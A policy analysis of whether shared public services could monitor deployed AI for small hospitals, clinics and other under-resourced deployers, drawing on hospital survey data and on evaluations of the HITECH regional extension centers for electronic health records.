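# Shared public services for monitoring deployed AI: what the HITECH extension centers teach

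## Why some organizations cannot monitor the AI they use

Post-deployment monitoring means checking how an AI system behaves, and what effects it has, after an organization starts using it. A large hospital chain can hire people to do this, but many clinics, small hospitals, schools and local governments that use AI cannot. A shared public monitoring service, either central or regional, could do some or all of the checking for many organizations at once. The United States tried something similar under the HITECH Act of 2009, when it funded regional extension centers to give small medical practices hands-on help with electronic records. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on what monitoring involves and what prevents small organizations from doing it.

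### A hospital with two AI systems

A hypothetical hospital has 20 beds and is 40 miles from the next one. Its electronic health record (EHR) software came with a tool that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A second system listens to each visit in the examination rooms and drafts the doctor's note. A small company sells this note-taker, which runs on a large language model built by another company. The hospital has no data scientist on staff, and the person who looks after the computers also looks after the phones.

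Real hospitals are close to this situation. The head of technology at Cherry County Hospital and Clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, said that AI already saves clinicians time there and reduces burnout (Zionts and Tahir, 2026, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*). More AI is coming, because many states are spending part of a $50 billion federal rural health program on it. Zionts and Tahir found it unclear how well those states will track the results.

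A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, as this hospital does. A developer builds an AI model or sells a product made from one. The hospital depends on at least three developers: the vendor of its records software, the seller of the note-taker, and the company that built the language model. The language model is general-purpose, meaning that many deployers can use it for many different tasks. A school, for example, may use the same model to draft lesson plans.

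To find out whether its sepsis tool works, the hospital needs ground truth, which here means knowing which patients really had sepsis. Somebody has to establish that by reading charts days or weeks after the score appeared. For the note-taker, ground truth is what the doctor and the patient actually said. Unless the hospital keeps the recording, the only check is the memory of the doctor who signs the note.

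An AI tool that performs well in its first month may not keep doing so, because of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, setting or accuracy that makes earlier tests of it unreliable. Drift can occur when the laboratory buys a new analyzer, a nursing home opens nearby, or the vendor ships an update. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that the performance of a model for diagnosing COVID-19 varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use. This figure is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the variation may be due to chance. A tool can also fit a place badly from its first day. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US records vendor, scored 0.63 on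 the same scale in an outside test, far below its advertised performance.

Small size makes monitoring harder. Suppose the hospital sees 24 cases of sepsis in a year and the tool flags 18 of them, or 75 percent. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 55 and 88 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Even after reading a year of charts, the hospital could not tell whether the tool was good or poor. Hiring a data scientist would not solve that problem, but pooling cases with other hospitals might. Brown and Davis (2026), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, found that studies of rural AI most often mentioned small data volumes and a lack of reliable data as difficulties, followed by a shortage of data science expertise at rural facilities.

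### What there is to watch

Monitoring involves more than checking accuracy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column below applies them to the 20-bed hospital.

| Category | What it covers | At the hospital |
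|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the sepsis score still pick out the right patients? |
| Operations | Whether the service stays up and consistent | Did scores stop arriving after last night's server failure? |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Do nurses ignore the alerts? Do doctors sign notes unread? |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Could an outsider get at the recordings of visits? |
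| Compliance | Adherence to laws, rules and standards | Does the recording respect state consent law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people, which NIST frames as "human flourishing" | Does the tool serve some groups of patients worse across the whole region? |

To develop the categories, NIST staff reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. (The report puts the total at over 250, but these counts add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the workshop notes by theme. This method can identify problems that practitioners run into, but it cannot show how common each one is. A 20-bed hospital probably did not take part, since more than half of the people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and the report focuses mainly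 on advanced generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

Even so, staff at a small hospital would recognize many of the problems the attendees described. Attendees said that monitoring is expensive and qualified people are hard to hire, and one warned that an organization without enough experts ends up with "blind spots and overconfidence." Ground truth is often late, expensive to collect or unavailable. Drift is hard to detect, and few organizations have decided in advance how large a fall in performance should trigger a review. Attendees did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Several saw little incentive to report incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm.

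A shared body could spread some of these costs. One team of experts could serve fifty hospitals, and one assessment of the commercial tools would be enough for all of them. Other barriers would remain no matter who did the monitoring. Monitoring depends heavily on the particular use, as Rao and colleagues stress, so a measure that suits the sepsis tool may be useless for the note-taker, and a measure that suits one hospital's workflow may mislead at another. Collecting the logs can itself expose private information. Developers also hold much of the information an outside monitor would need about a model, and they regard some of it as a trade secret. The report lists who should do the monitoring as an open question.

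### How unequal the checking is

The most reliable data on who monitors AI comes from hospitals, because the American Hospital Association runs a federally funded survey of their information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers from 2024. It defines predictive AI as models that classify patients or give them a risk score, as the sepsis tool does. It gives separate figures for critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small and remote hospitals.

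| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI in the EHR | Check accuracy | Check for bias | Monitor after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

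The last three columns show the share of hospitals using predictive AI that checked all or most of their models on their own or their health system's data. Chang and colleagues do not label the breakdown by hospital type this way, but no other reading fits its figures. Counting every hospital that checked at least a few of its models gives 82 percent for accuracy, 74 percent for bias and 79 percent for monitoring after launch.

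Rural hospitals monitor their AI less than urban ones do, but independence seems to matter more than location. Only 38 percent of independent hospitals with predictive AI monitor most of it after launch, compared with 62 percent of those in hospital systems. A system is already a kind of shared service, because headquarters can employ one team for all its members. The gap therefore suggests that a shared monitoring service could help, but does not prove it, because system hospitals also differ from independent ones in size and money. Monitoring also varies by records vendor. Among hospitals that use the market leader's software, 63 percent monitor most of their models after launch, compared with 49 percent of the others.

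Larger hospitals have a monitoring gap too. Multiplying the columns shows that about 27 percent of critical access hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they monitor most of it. The figure for other hospitals is about 31 percent, because many more of them use predictive AI. But small hospitals have fewer ways to close the gap. They usually buy their tools ready-made. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 23 percent of independent hospitals had developed any of it themselves, compared with 55 percent of hospitals in systems.

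Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues found the same divide in the 2023 survey. According to the university's summary of the study, 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models checked them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, and hospitals with more money and technical expertise did so more often. Most of the apparent jump from those figures to the 82 and 74 percent of 2024 comes from a difference in counting. Chang and colleagues found that in 2023, 80 percent of hospitals had checked at least a few models for accuracy but only 63 percent had checked all or most, and Nong's 61 percent clearly belongs with the stricter count. On that count, accuracy checks still rose from 63 to 71 percent and bias checks from 44 to 57 percent. Monitoring after launch has no earlier figure for comparison, because the survey first asked about it in 2024.

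The figures also depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and reports rates of 65.6 percent for accuracy, 52.9 percent for bias and 53.3 percent for monitoring after launch, each about four to six points lower than Chang and colleagues found. It counted 1,752 hospitals as users of predictive AI, while Chang and colleagues counted 1,587. The larger group includes hospitals whose models run outside the EHR, and these hospitals presumably check less. In that group, 32.6 percent of hospitals did none of the three checks on most of their models.

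All of these percentages rest on what one person at each hospital reported, typically the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The survey form has a single line on monitoring after launch, with nothing on how a hospital monitors, how often, or what it found. A hospital that reviewed thirty charts once, a year after launch, can give the same answer as one that reviews its alerts every morning. Checks on data from "your hospital or health system" also count, so a small hospital in a large chain may answer yes because of a test done in the city. The share of respondents who answered "don't know" was 15 percent for accuracy, 21 percent for bias and 18 percent for monitoring after launch. If those answers are in the denominator, as the notes to the figures imply, only about 3 percent of hospitals said outright that they monitor nothing, and most of the hospitals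 that did not report monitoring answered "don't know."

### Adoption has run ahead

Newer data measure hospitals' use of AI better than their monitoring of it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Sixty-nine percent used predictive AI, 77 percent used generative AI, and 73 percent had AI note-takers. The share using generative AI inside the EHR, the only kind of generative AI the 2024 survey covered, rose from 31.5 to 61 percent in a year.

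Small hospitals took part in that rush. After adjusting for size, ownership, system membership and other traits, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. For generative AI, the gap was 3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Note-takers depend less on well-structured data than risk scores do, which probably helps explain the smaller gap. The most careful hospitals were not always the first to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues observed that in 2024, hospitals with thorough local checks on their predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI in the coming year than to be using it already.

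The article on the 2025 survey does not report how many hospitals monitor their AI note-takers, although the questionnaire included a question on it. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) has a separate item on generative AI, again with one line for everything that happens after launch. For the following year, the American Hospital Association (2026) added a question on the use of AI agents, which complete tasks such as scheduling on their own, but none on whether anybody monitors them.

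Small hospitals also seem to have less money for monitoring AI, though the evidence is weaker because it comes from a small commercial poll. The Advisory Board (2025) reported the poll, in which Black Book Research, a market research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders. Small hospitals had set aside a median of 2.3 percent of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8 percent at large health systems. The smaller share also comes out of a smaller budget, so it is unlikely to pay for a data scientist.

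The hospital association's survey does not cover schools or city offices. The closest evidence on government in the NIST report is a judgment, quoted by Rao and colleagues, that many federal agencies lack "critical capacity regarding algorithmic oversight." If federal agencies are short of people who can do this work, a county office probably has none, though this is an inference, not a survey finding. Monitoring may also be harder for some of these organizations than for a hospital. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but a teacher who uses a chatbot to draft comments on essays gets no similar evidence of whether the comments were right. The school would have to create its ground truth by having people grade them.

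### Advice, tools and watching

A 20-bed hospital is an under-resourced deployer, meaning it lacks the staff, data and money to check for itself how its AI systems perform. A shared body could give it advice, provide it with tools, or monitor the systems on its behalf, which are very different commitments.

An adviser who knows the field can explain what to ask the records vendor, which outcomes to record, and how large a fall in accuracy should worry the staff, but the hospital still has to do the work. Tools can do part of it. A program might match last month's sepsis scores to the final diagnoses, or run a set of test conversations through the note-taker. But problems will go unnoticed unless someone checks the dashboard, and at this hospital that job would fall to the person who also looks after the phones.

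Watching means that the shared body receives the scores and outcomes, does the calculation, notices any fall in performance and calls the hospital. Of the three, only watching relieves hospital staff of a job they have no capacity to do. It also requires far more from everyone involved. The hospital has to send out data, or at least results computed from it, every month, the developers have to cooperate, and somebody needs the authority to have a failing tool switched off.

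The extension centers supplied advice, much of it hands-on. Their record is therefore good evidence on whether a public program can reach small medical practices and help them through a technical change they could not manage alone. It is only partly relevant to monitoring, because a practice that has learned to use its electronic records no longer needs its adviser, while a hospital with a sepsis model needs someone to monitor the model for as long as it runs.

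## How the HITECH extension centers worked and what they achieved

In 2008, only 13 percent of American doctors working outside hospitals had even a basic electronic health record (EHR), according to *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program* (Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, 2014), and small practices lagged behind large ones. The HITECH Act offered those practices incentive payments if their doctors put an EHR to approved uses, and extension centers to help them qualify.

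### The centers and their money

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology ran the extension centers and modeled them on the agricultural extension service, which Congress authorized more than a century ago. In that service, the Department of Agriculture coordinates the work nationally while local experts bring new methods to farmers who might not otherwise hear of them. Two earlier projects, in Massachusetts and New York City, had already applied the idea to health care, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (2016). The program was for practices with fewer than ten clinicians, practices with many poor or uninsured patients, community health centers, rural clinics and critical access hospitals. Many of the under-resourced health care organizations that deploy AI today would have qualified.

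In 2010 the office signed 62 four-year agreements with 60 nonprofit organizations. Some were universities, consulting organizations or networks of health centers, and 14 were new. Lynch and colleagues report that the agreements averaged $11.6 million and ranged from $4.5 million to $29.9 million, depending largely on how many clinicians a center planned to support. The program cost over $700 million ($720 million by their count), and its goal was to help at least 100,000 clinicians.

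Each center received between $500,000 and $750,000 a year for the first two years. The rest of its money for hands-on help depended on results, up to $5,000 per clinician. The center earned this in installments at three milestones: when the clinician enrolled, when the clinician adopted an EHR, and when the clinician reached meaningful use, the federal list of things a practice had to do with its EHR. The fixed grants to 60 centers add up to between $60 million and $90 million, roughly a tenth of the program's cost. A center therefore earned most of its money by moving people through the milestones, and a doctor who bought an EHR and then stalled cost it the last installment. (These terms also left some new centers short of cash at the start.)

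Clients were supposed to cover 10 percent of the cost, but 40 of the centers charged nothing, and some of these counted the hours that a practice's own staff spent on the project as its contribution. The others charged fees. In Louisiana, for example, a solo doctor with paper records paid $1,250, and a practice of ten paid $3,500. The American Institutes for Research studied 17 centers closely and found that four had dropped their fees because charging made it hard to enroll doctors.

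### The payments to doctors

The incentive payments came from a separate and far larger fund. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes. To qualify under Medicare, doctors had to show meaningful use of an EHR. In 2012, the first stage of meaningful use consisted of 15 required objectives and any five from a list of ten more. The required objectives included prescribing electronically, keeping an up-to-date list of each patient's medications, and recording whether patients smoked. From 2015, Medicare would cut its payments to doctors who did not show meaningful use.

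The Congressional Budget Office expected the incentives to cost $30 billion between 2011 and 2019, according to *Electronic Health Records* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The $30 billion was about 40 times the extension centers' budget. In 2011, a solo doctor was offered free help from the local center and up to $18,000 from Medicare in the first year alone.

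The centers' staff saw how much the Medicaid payments for adopting EHRs mattered when the payments came late. Each state started its own payments, and some took years. When evaluators first visited, about two years after the centers won their grants, three of the nine state payment programs involved were not yet running. One staff member told them that doctors there were willing to adopt an EHR but had no reason to do it without the payments. A monitoring service for AI would have no similar payments to encourage its use unless somebody created them.

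### What the staff did

The federal office let each center organize itself, and three types emerged. Eight of the 17 centers in the case studies worked mainly as consultants. Managers with a business background ran them like small firms and treated technical help as a product to sell or give away. Four were conveners, which spent much of their time bringing together medical societies, state agencies and other local groups and sending them out to the practices. Three were constituency centers, run by organizations that already had members or clients and added EHR help to their existing services. The other two mixed these types.

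Most centers offered much the same services. In a survey that every center answered, at least 92 percent said they helped practices with meaningful use, and as many helped them protect privacy and security, assess their needs, redesign office routines, choose an EHR, and deal with its vendor. Only about half helped install software or train staff to use it, and slightly fewer advised on hardware, because vendors usually did that work.

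Staff gave most of their help in person at the practice, and most contacted their clients at least every two weeks. They asked what had happened since the last contact, agreed on the next step and dealt with any problems. One staff member described the method as "general pressure relentlessly applied." Some led doctors through each screen and sat with them when they lost their tempers or cried. Others handed out toolkits and assignments and came back to check on progress, partly because they had no time to do more. The American Institutes for Research did not measure how many hours of help a typical practice received, so its evaluation can't show how much help was needed to achieve a given result.

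Few people in 2010 knew both medicine and computing, so centers built teams that combined technicians with nurses and former practice managers. In rural areas, where many doctors distrusted government programs and outsiders, centers hired local people who knew the clinics. Centers also put practices that used the same EHR in touch with one another, because together those doctors could often solve problems that center staff, who dealt with dozens of products, could not.

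The federal office supported this work with an online library, training courses and a shared database. To get paid, a center had to record every client's progress in the database. By July 2013 the database had more than 1,200 users and held 1.7 million data elements, according to Lynch and colleagues. At the centers' request, the office later added a way to record what was holding each practice back. The database is the part of the program that most resembles monitoring, and it probably worked because payment depended on it. However, it tracked only whether doctors were using their EHRs and did not measure whether patients benefited.

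### How many practices the centers reached

By June 2013 the centers had enrolled 133,922 primary care clinicians in nearly 30,000 practices. That was 44 percent of primary care clinicians nationwide, and the share in rural areas was 52 percent. The centers had enrolled at least one clinician at 83 percent of federally qualified health centers, which serve poor communities, and at 78 percent of critical access hospitals, a category that would include the 20-bed hospital.

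| Setting, June 2013 | Clinicians enrolled | Using an EHR | Reached meaningful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small primary care practices | 48,765 | 84% | 52% |
| Public hospital clinics and other underserved settings | 38,029 | 86% | 45% |
| Groups of small practices | 20,183 | 90% | 58% |
| Federally qualified health centers | 16,911 | 92% | 38% |
| Rural clinics, small rural and critical access hospitals | 10,034 | 82% | 37% |
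| All | 133,922 | 86% | 48% |

This is impressive reach for a voluntary program aimed at busy and often skeptical people. It is also the best evidence in the record that a public service can start working with small organizations across an entire country within about three years.

Enrolling providers was easier than getting results, especially at the smallest hospitals. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2013) shows that 29 percent of critical access hospitals received a Medicare incentive payment for 2012, compared with 55 percent of ordinary acute care hospitals. Rural clinics and hospitals also had the lowest rate of meaningful use in the table. The late start of Medicaid payments may explain some of the low figures, since health centers and rural clinics treat many Medicaid patients.

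Lynch and all seven co-authors worked for the office that ran the program, and their study describes the enrolled clinicians without comparing them with anyone else. Some of those clinicians already had an EHR when they enrolled, but almost all of these needed to upgrade or replace it to qualify for payments. By December 2014, the office had counted more than 100,000 participants who had reached meaningful use, and the program had met its target. But EHR use was rising among doctors everywhere, so the count doesn't show how many participants would have reached meaningful use without a center.

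### The 2016 evaluation

The office had hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organization, to answer that question. Its evaluators started from a national list of physicians and the program's client records. For each participant, they looked for a nonparticipant with a similar propensity score, the estimated probability that a doctor with certain characteristics would enroll. Doctors with the same score should be alike, on average, in the characteristics used to calculate it, so later differences between participants and nonparticipants are easier to credit to the program. The method cannot balance characteristics the evaluators did not measure, such as how much a doctor liked computers.

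They sampled 4,638 primary care physicians from the matched pairs and sent them a questionnaire between April and September 2014. Half replied, including 56 percent of participants and 44 percent of nonparticipants. They limited the main analysis to the 1,733 respondents who worked in small practices or in large ones with many poor or uninsured patients. A longer telephone survey then reached 1,079 doctors who had EHRs. The figures below are adjusted for remaining differences between the groups, such as the share of patients on Medicare.

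| Outcome | Participants | Nonparticipants |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an EHR, among doctors without one earlier | 89% | 58% |
| Used any EHR in 2014 | 95% | 69% |
| Had received an incentive payment by May 2014 | 68% | 12% |
| *Among doctors with EHRs:* | | |
| Found it hard to redesign office routines | 54% | 51% |
| Found it hard to train staff | 50% | 46% |
| Found it hard to protect privacy and security | 16% | 9% |
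| Routinely reported quality measures to government | 83% | 73% |
| Agreed that EHRs help deliver better care | 74% | 80% |

The first row excludes doctors who had an EHR by 2009 and participants who had one before they enrolled. This makes it the fairer test of adoption, because a center cannot take credit for a system a doctor already had.

The differences in adoption and payment are very large, but participants did not report less difficulty. On six of the eight tasks in the survey, the two groups reported about the same amount of trouble, and on the other two (privacy, and working out what software they needed) participants reported more. The help may have made little difference to how hard the work was, or the centers may have taken on the doctors who were struggling most and brought them level with the rest. Without a survey from before the program, there is no way to tell which explanation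 is right.

Participants were also less likely to say that EHRs helped them deliver better care. The evaluators suggest that doctors who adopted an EHR on their own valued it more, while the centers brought in skeptics. That is plausible, and it should worry anyone planning a monitoring service, because a practice that installs something to earn a payment may have little interest in whether it works.

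Participants were 10 percentage points more likely to report quality measures routinely, the largest gap among the 14 EHR features in the survey. This is the most encouraging result for monitoring, because it means that small practices can, with help, send performance figures to an outside body. The participants also had a strong incentive, since reporting was a condition of payment.

### How much of the gap the centers caused

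Doctors chose whether to enroll in the centers rather than being assigned at random, and those who wanted the incentive payment had the most reason to enroll. Many of them might have adopted an EHR and claimed the payment without a center's help.

The matching did not remove this problem. In the evaluation, 35 percent of participants had acquired their current EHR in 2009 or earlier, compared with 21 percent of nonparticipants. The centers cannot have caused that difference, because the first of them won funding in February 2010. The American Institutes for Research reads it as a sign that the centers attracted early adopters who needed help with meaningful use. It is equally a sign that participants were keener on electronic records before the program existed, which the matching missed. The main comparison leaves out the early adopters, but the doctors who remain may differ in the same way.

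The comparison of payments has another weakness. Help was usually free, so doctors who wanted the payment had every reason to sign up, and the nonparticipants would therefore include many who had no interest in it. That would help explain why 69 percent of nonparticipants used an EHR but only 12 percent had received a payment. Their payment rate is little guide to what participants would have done without a center.

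Federal auditors found a smaller difference than the 2016 evaluation, in which participants were nearly six times as likely as others to have received a payment. GAO (2012) reported that professionals who had signed up with an extension center were more than twice as likely as others to receive a Medicare payment for 2011. In GAO's 2013 follow-up, which had more complete data, the shares receiving a payment for that year were 23.5 percent of participants and 8.8 percent of others, a ratio of 2.7. For 2012 they were 54.2 percent and 28.2 percent, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio fell while the gap grew from about 15 to 26 percentage points because payments became more common in both groups.

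Much of the disagreement comes from who was counted. The GAO figures cover all professionals eligible for Medicare payments, including specialists, optometrists and doctors in large groups with their own computer staff. The evaluation looked only at primary care physicians in small or underserved practices, where doing without help is harder. Still, 28 percent of the professionals without a center had received a Medicare payment for 2012, while the evaluation found that only 12 percent of unassisted physicians had received a payment from either program by May 2014. Both figures can be right only if unassisted doctors in small practices fared far worse than unassisted professionals overall, so the 56-point gap in payments deserves less weight than its size suggests.

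The GAO ratios don't adjust for differences between the groups either, and signing up with a center was not the strongest predictor of payment. Professionals who had taken part in an earlier Medicare program that paid for electronic prescribing were almost four times as likely as others to receive an EHR payment for 2011. Those who billed Medicare the most were more than three times as likely to receive one as those who billed the least. Professionals who were used to claiming such payments, or had more to gain from them, were more likely to claim this one.

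The evaluators tried to deal with self-selection in an appendix. They first repeated the matching with the extra information from the questionnaire, then used instrumental variables. An instrumental variable is something that affects whether a doctor enrolls but has no other influence on the outcome. It lets researchers compare doctors who were more likely to enroll because of where they happened to practice with doctors who were less likely to. The evaluators' instruments were the number of teaching physicians in each county in 2005 and the number of hospitals there with ties to a medical school in 2010.

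The table shows their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A ratio of 1 means participants and nonparticipants had the same odds. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Method | Adopting an EHR | Receiving a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 6.5 (4.9 to 8.7) | 18.3 (12.9 to 26.1) |
| Second round of matching | 5.7 (4.0 to 8.0) | 17.5 (12.2 to 25.2) |
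| Instrumental variables | 10.2 (4.5 to 22.8) | 12.1 (6.3 to 23.3) |

All six estimates are far above 1, which is somewhat reassuring. But the second round of matching, like the first, can only balance what the evaluators measured. The instrumental variables could in principle account for unmeasured differences, but only if medical schools influenced local doctors' EHRs solely through the extension centers, which is doubtful. A county with a teaching hospital may also have a health system that helps nearby practices with their records. In the evaluation's telephone survey, 32 percent of nonparticipants had received help from a hospital or health system, compared with 20 percent of participants.

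The evaluators ran the same three kinds of analysis on payments to about 178,000 primary care physicians, using only administrative records. They write that the odds ratio fell with each stricter method, but in their table this is true only of solo practices (from 44 to 38 to 28) and two-doctor practices. For all physicians, the ratio fell from 38 to 36, then rose to 37. Self-selection may therefore have inflated the results most in the smallest practices, which were the program's main concern, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

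The low response rate matters less. Only half of the doctors replied, and satisfied clients may have been more willing to, but correcting for this barely changed the results. The evaluators had randomly varied the type of mail and the reward for answering, from nothing to $10, so they could estimate how reluctant responders differed from eager ones.

It is also unclear who got help. In the telephone survey, 46 percent of participants and 25 percent of nonparticipants said they had received help from an extension center or an affiliate. Many centers used other names or worked through contractors, so some clients may not have known who was helping them. Some nonparticipants may have gone to a center's workshops without enrolling, in which case the comparison understates what the centers did. Some participants may have received very little beyond the enrollment form.

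Clients who spoke to the evaluators were sure they could not have reached meaningful use alone. Their accounts and the size of the gaps make it likely that the centers led some practices to adopt EHRs, or to adopt them sooner. The 31-point difference in adoption probably overstates that effect.

### What each additional adopter cost

Dividing $700 million by about 134,000 enrolled clinicians gives roughly $5,200 each. If the whole 31-point gap in adoption were due to the centers, 100 enrollments, costing about $520,000, would have produced 31 adopters who would otherwise have kept using paper records, or about $17,000 per additional adopter.

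The figure is rough and probably too low. The 31-point gap applies only to doctors who did not already have an EHR, and about 35 percent of participants had one by 2009. Applying the gap to the other 65 percent gives about 20 additional adopters per 100 enrollments, at $26,000 each. If self-selection accounts for half of the gap, the cost per additional adopter doubles to $52,000.

Other problems bias the calculation in both directions. The survey covered physicians, but about a quarter of the enrolled clinicians were nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others. The total includes money for helping rural hospitals, which the count of clinicians does not properly reflect. It leaves out the incentive payments and the time practices spent on the work. Some of the additional adopters would have bought an EHR a few years later, so the program only sped up their purchase. But the calculation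 gives the centers no credit for doctors who already had an EHR and learned to use it better.

Even the lowest figure, $5,200, is the cost per practice that changed, not per practice served. A planner who budgeted that amount per client for a monitoring service would assume that every client needed the service and benefited from it. The $5,200 also paid for a job that ended, whereas monitoring would be ongoing.

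### Whether patients got better care

The national evaluation did not cover patient outcomes. The best evidence on care comes from New York City, where the health department had been helping small practices, many of them in poor neighborhoods, since 2008. It gave them EHR software with built-in prompts for clinicians and sent staff to help on site. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians Need Technical Assistance to Improve Patient Care With EHRs* reports that the program reached 3,300 physicians in 600 practices. In 2010 the department also set up a federally funded extension center.

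Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2013) tested whether the help had improved care. According to *Bringing High Performing Systems to Small Practices* (Parsons 2013), a report on the grant that supported the work, they used insurance claims from 13 private insurers for 2007 to 2010 to calculate standard measures of quality, such as the share of eligible women screened for breast cancer. They then compared the program's physicians with matched physicians in New York State who had not taken part, from before the EHR arrived until up to two years afterward.

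Overall, the program's physicians improved no more than the comparison group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, those who received eight or more visits from technical staff did better on some measures, including breast cancer screening and retinal exams, while those who had an EHR but little or no help showed no gain. Medical Xpress' *Electronic health records with technical assistance can improve patient care* (2013) describes the effective help as sustained and "high-intensity."

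Insurance claims make this a more demanding test than most. An EHR makes it easier to record what a doctor does, so a practice's own records can show better care when only the record keeping has improved. A claim shows that somebody billed for the service. Studies that relied on practices' records found more positive results. *Sustained Improvement in Clinical Preventive Service Delivery Among Independent Primary Care Practices* (Wang, Sebek and colleagues, 2013) followed 151 practices in the same program for two years and found significant gains on four measures, including blood pressure control and help for smokers to quit. But it reported trends over time, which alone cannot separate the program's effect from better documentation or from improvements happening everywhere.

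The finding about eight visits has its own weakness, because Ryan and colleagues did not randomly assign the number of visits. A practice that accepted eight visits may have been unusually determined to improve, and might have improved with four. A later draft analysis that Parsons summarizes was also mixed. Technical help was associated with better scores on some measures, but not on the cardiovascular measures that the city was rewarding with extra payments. For those, the payments themselves seemed to make the difference.

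The city tested those payments in an experiment. It gave quarterly performance reports to 140 small practices and paid a randomly chosen half for meeting targets on aspirin, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Care on those measures improved by 5 to 8 percentage points more in the paid group. Every practice received the reports, but in a survey at the end, clinicians in the paid practices were more likely to say they had looked at them and used visits from improvement staff. If a monitoring service only sends its findings to clinics, many of those findings will probably go unread.

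New York's experience also casts doubt on how the national program paid its centers. A center received its last installment for a doctor when that doctor reached meaningful use, and it earned nothing extra for an eighth visit or for better patient care.

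## Where the extension centers fell short

Most of what is known about problems inside the program comes from people who worked in it or with it. The American Institutes for Research held 204 interviews with 259 people at 17 centers, including managers, subcontractors, clients, vendors and local partners. It chose centers with high, average and low shares of clients reaching meaningful use, and one of the 18 it approached declined. It also held focus groups with staff from 22 more centers, and every center answered a 21-question survey about its organization, prices and services.

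Interviews like these can show that a problem existed, how it arose and what people tried, but not how many doctors missed meaningful use because of it. They also cannot show how common the problem was, because the evaluators did not choose centers or interviewees at random. The survey gives firmer counts, but only of things like fees and subcontracts at one point in time. About two thirds of the interviews took place well before any center's grant was due to end, so what those people said about the ending was a prediction. *REC Program Evaluation Interim Report* (Farrar, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes these 138 interviews, conducted in the summer of 2012 for the first nine case studies.

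### Vendors

Vendors were the centers' most persistent problem. One staff member compared buying an EHR to receiving a car in several boxes, with the seat belts due in a couple of weeks. Doctors could claim incentive payments only if they used a federally certified EHR, so many of them assumed that any certified product would do what meaningful use required. Center staff said that some certified products could not produce the reports a doctor needed to qualify, and that others could not connect to the state's immunization registry.

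Interviewees attributed the poor quality to the incentive payments, which were available for only a few years and led new vendors to rush products to market. Staff also complained of misleading advertising, inadequate training, long waits for support, and extra fees for functions the product could not work without. In rare cases, a practice had to abandon its EHR and start again.

Some centers tried to bargain with vendors on behalf of all their clients at once. They drafted contract terms that fixed the amount of training, listed every fee, and let a practice move its data to another product without penalty. Large vendors were reluctant to take part, and one center chose its preferred vendors but never completed the contract negotiations. Doctors also showed little interest. They tended to buy what a colleague recommended, and some vendors offered better prices on the open market than through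 the centers.

Other centers tried to solve problems as they came up. The center for Minnesota and North Dakota met six of the area's top vendors at least every quarter to pass on complaints. Staff elsewhere called vendors for individual clients, but Farrar and colleagues found that vendors often refused to discuss support with anyone except the client, and responded no better to a center than to a doctor. Staff then coached the practice instead to send its request to the right person, keep a record and follow up. A few centers avoided vendors altogether because they feared that angry doctors would associate the center with the product. The evaluators found no approach that worked generally.

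An employee of one vendor thought the centers worked with too many vendors. This person argued that nobody could know all 700 vendors and 1,300 certified products on the market, so a center should work mainly with about five vendors. There is a good case for this, because staff could learn five products properly, and a vendor would find it harder to ignore a center with hundreds of clients on its product. But the advice also suited any vendor likely to be among the five. Most centers in the first case studies insisted on neutrality, since doctors trusted an adviser with nothing to sell, and a practice with unusual needs might want a product outside the five. The employee said that market results had settled the question, but the evaluation does not compare centers that favored certain vendors with centers that did not.

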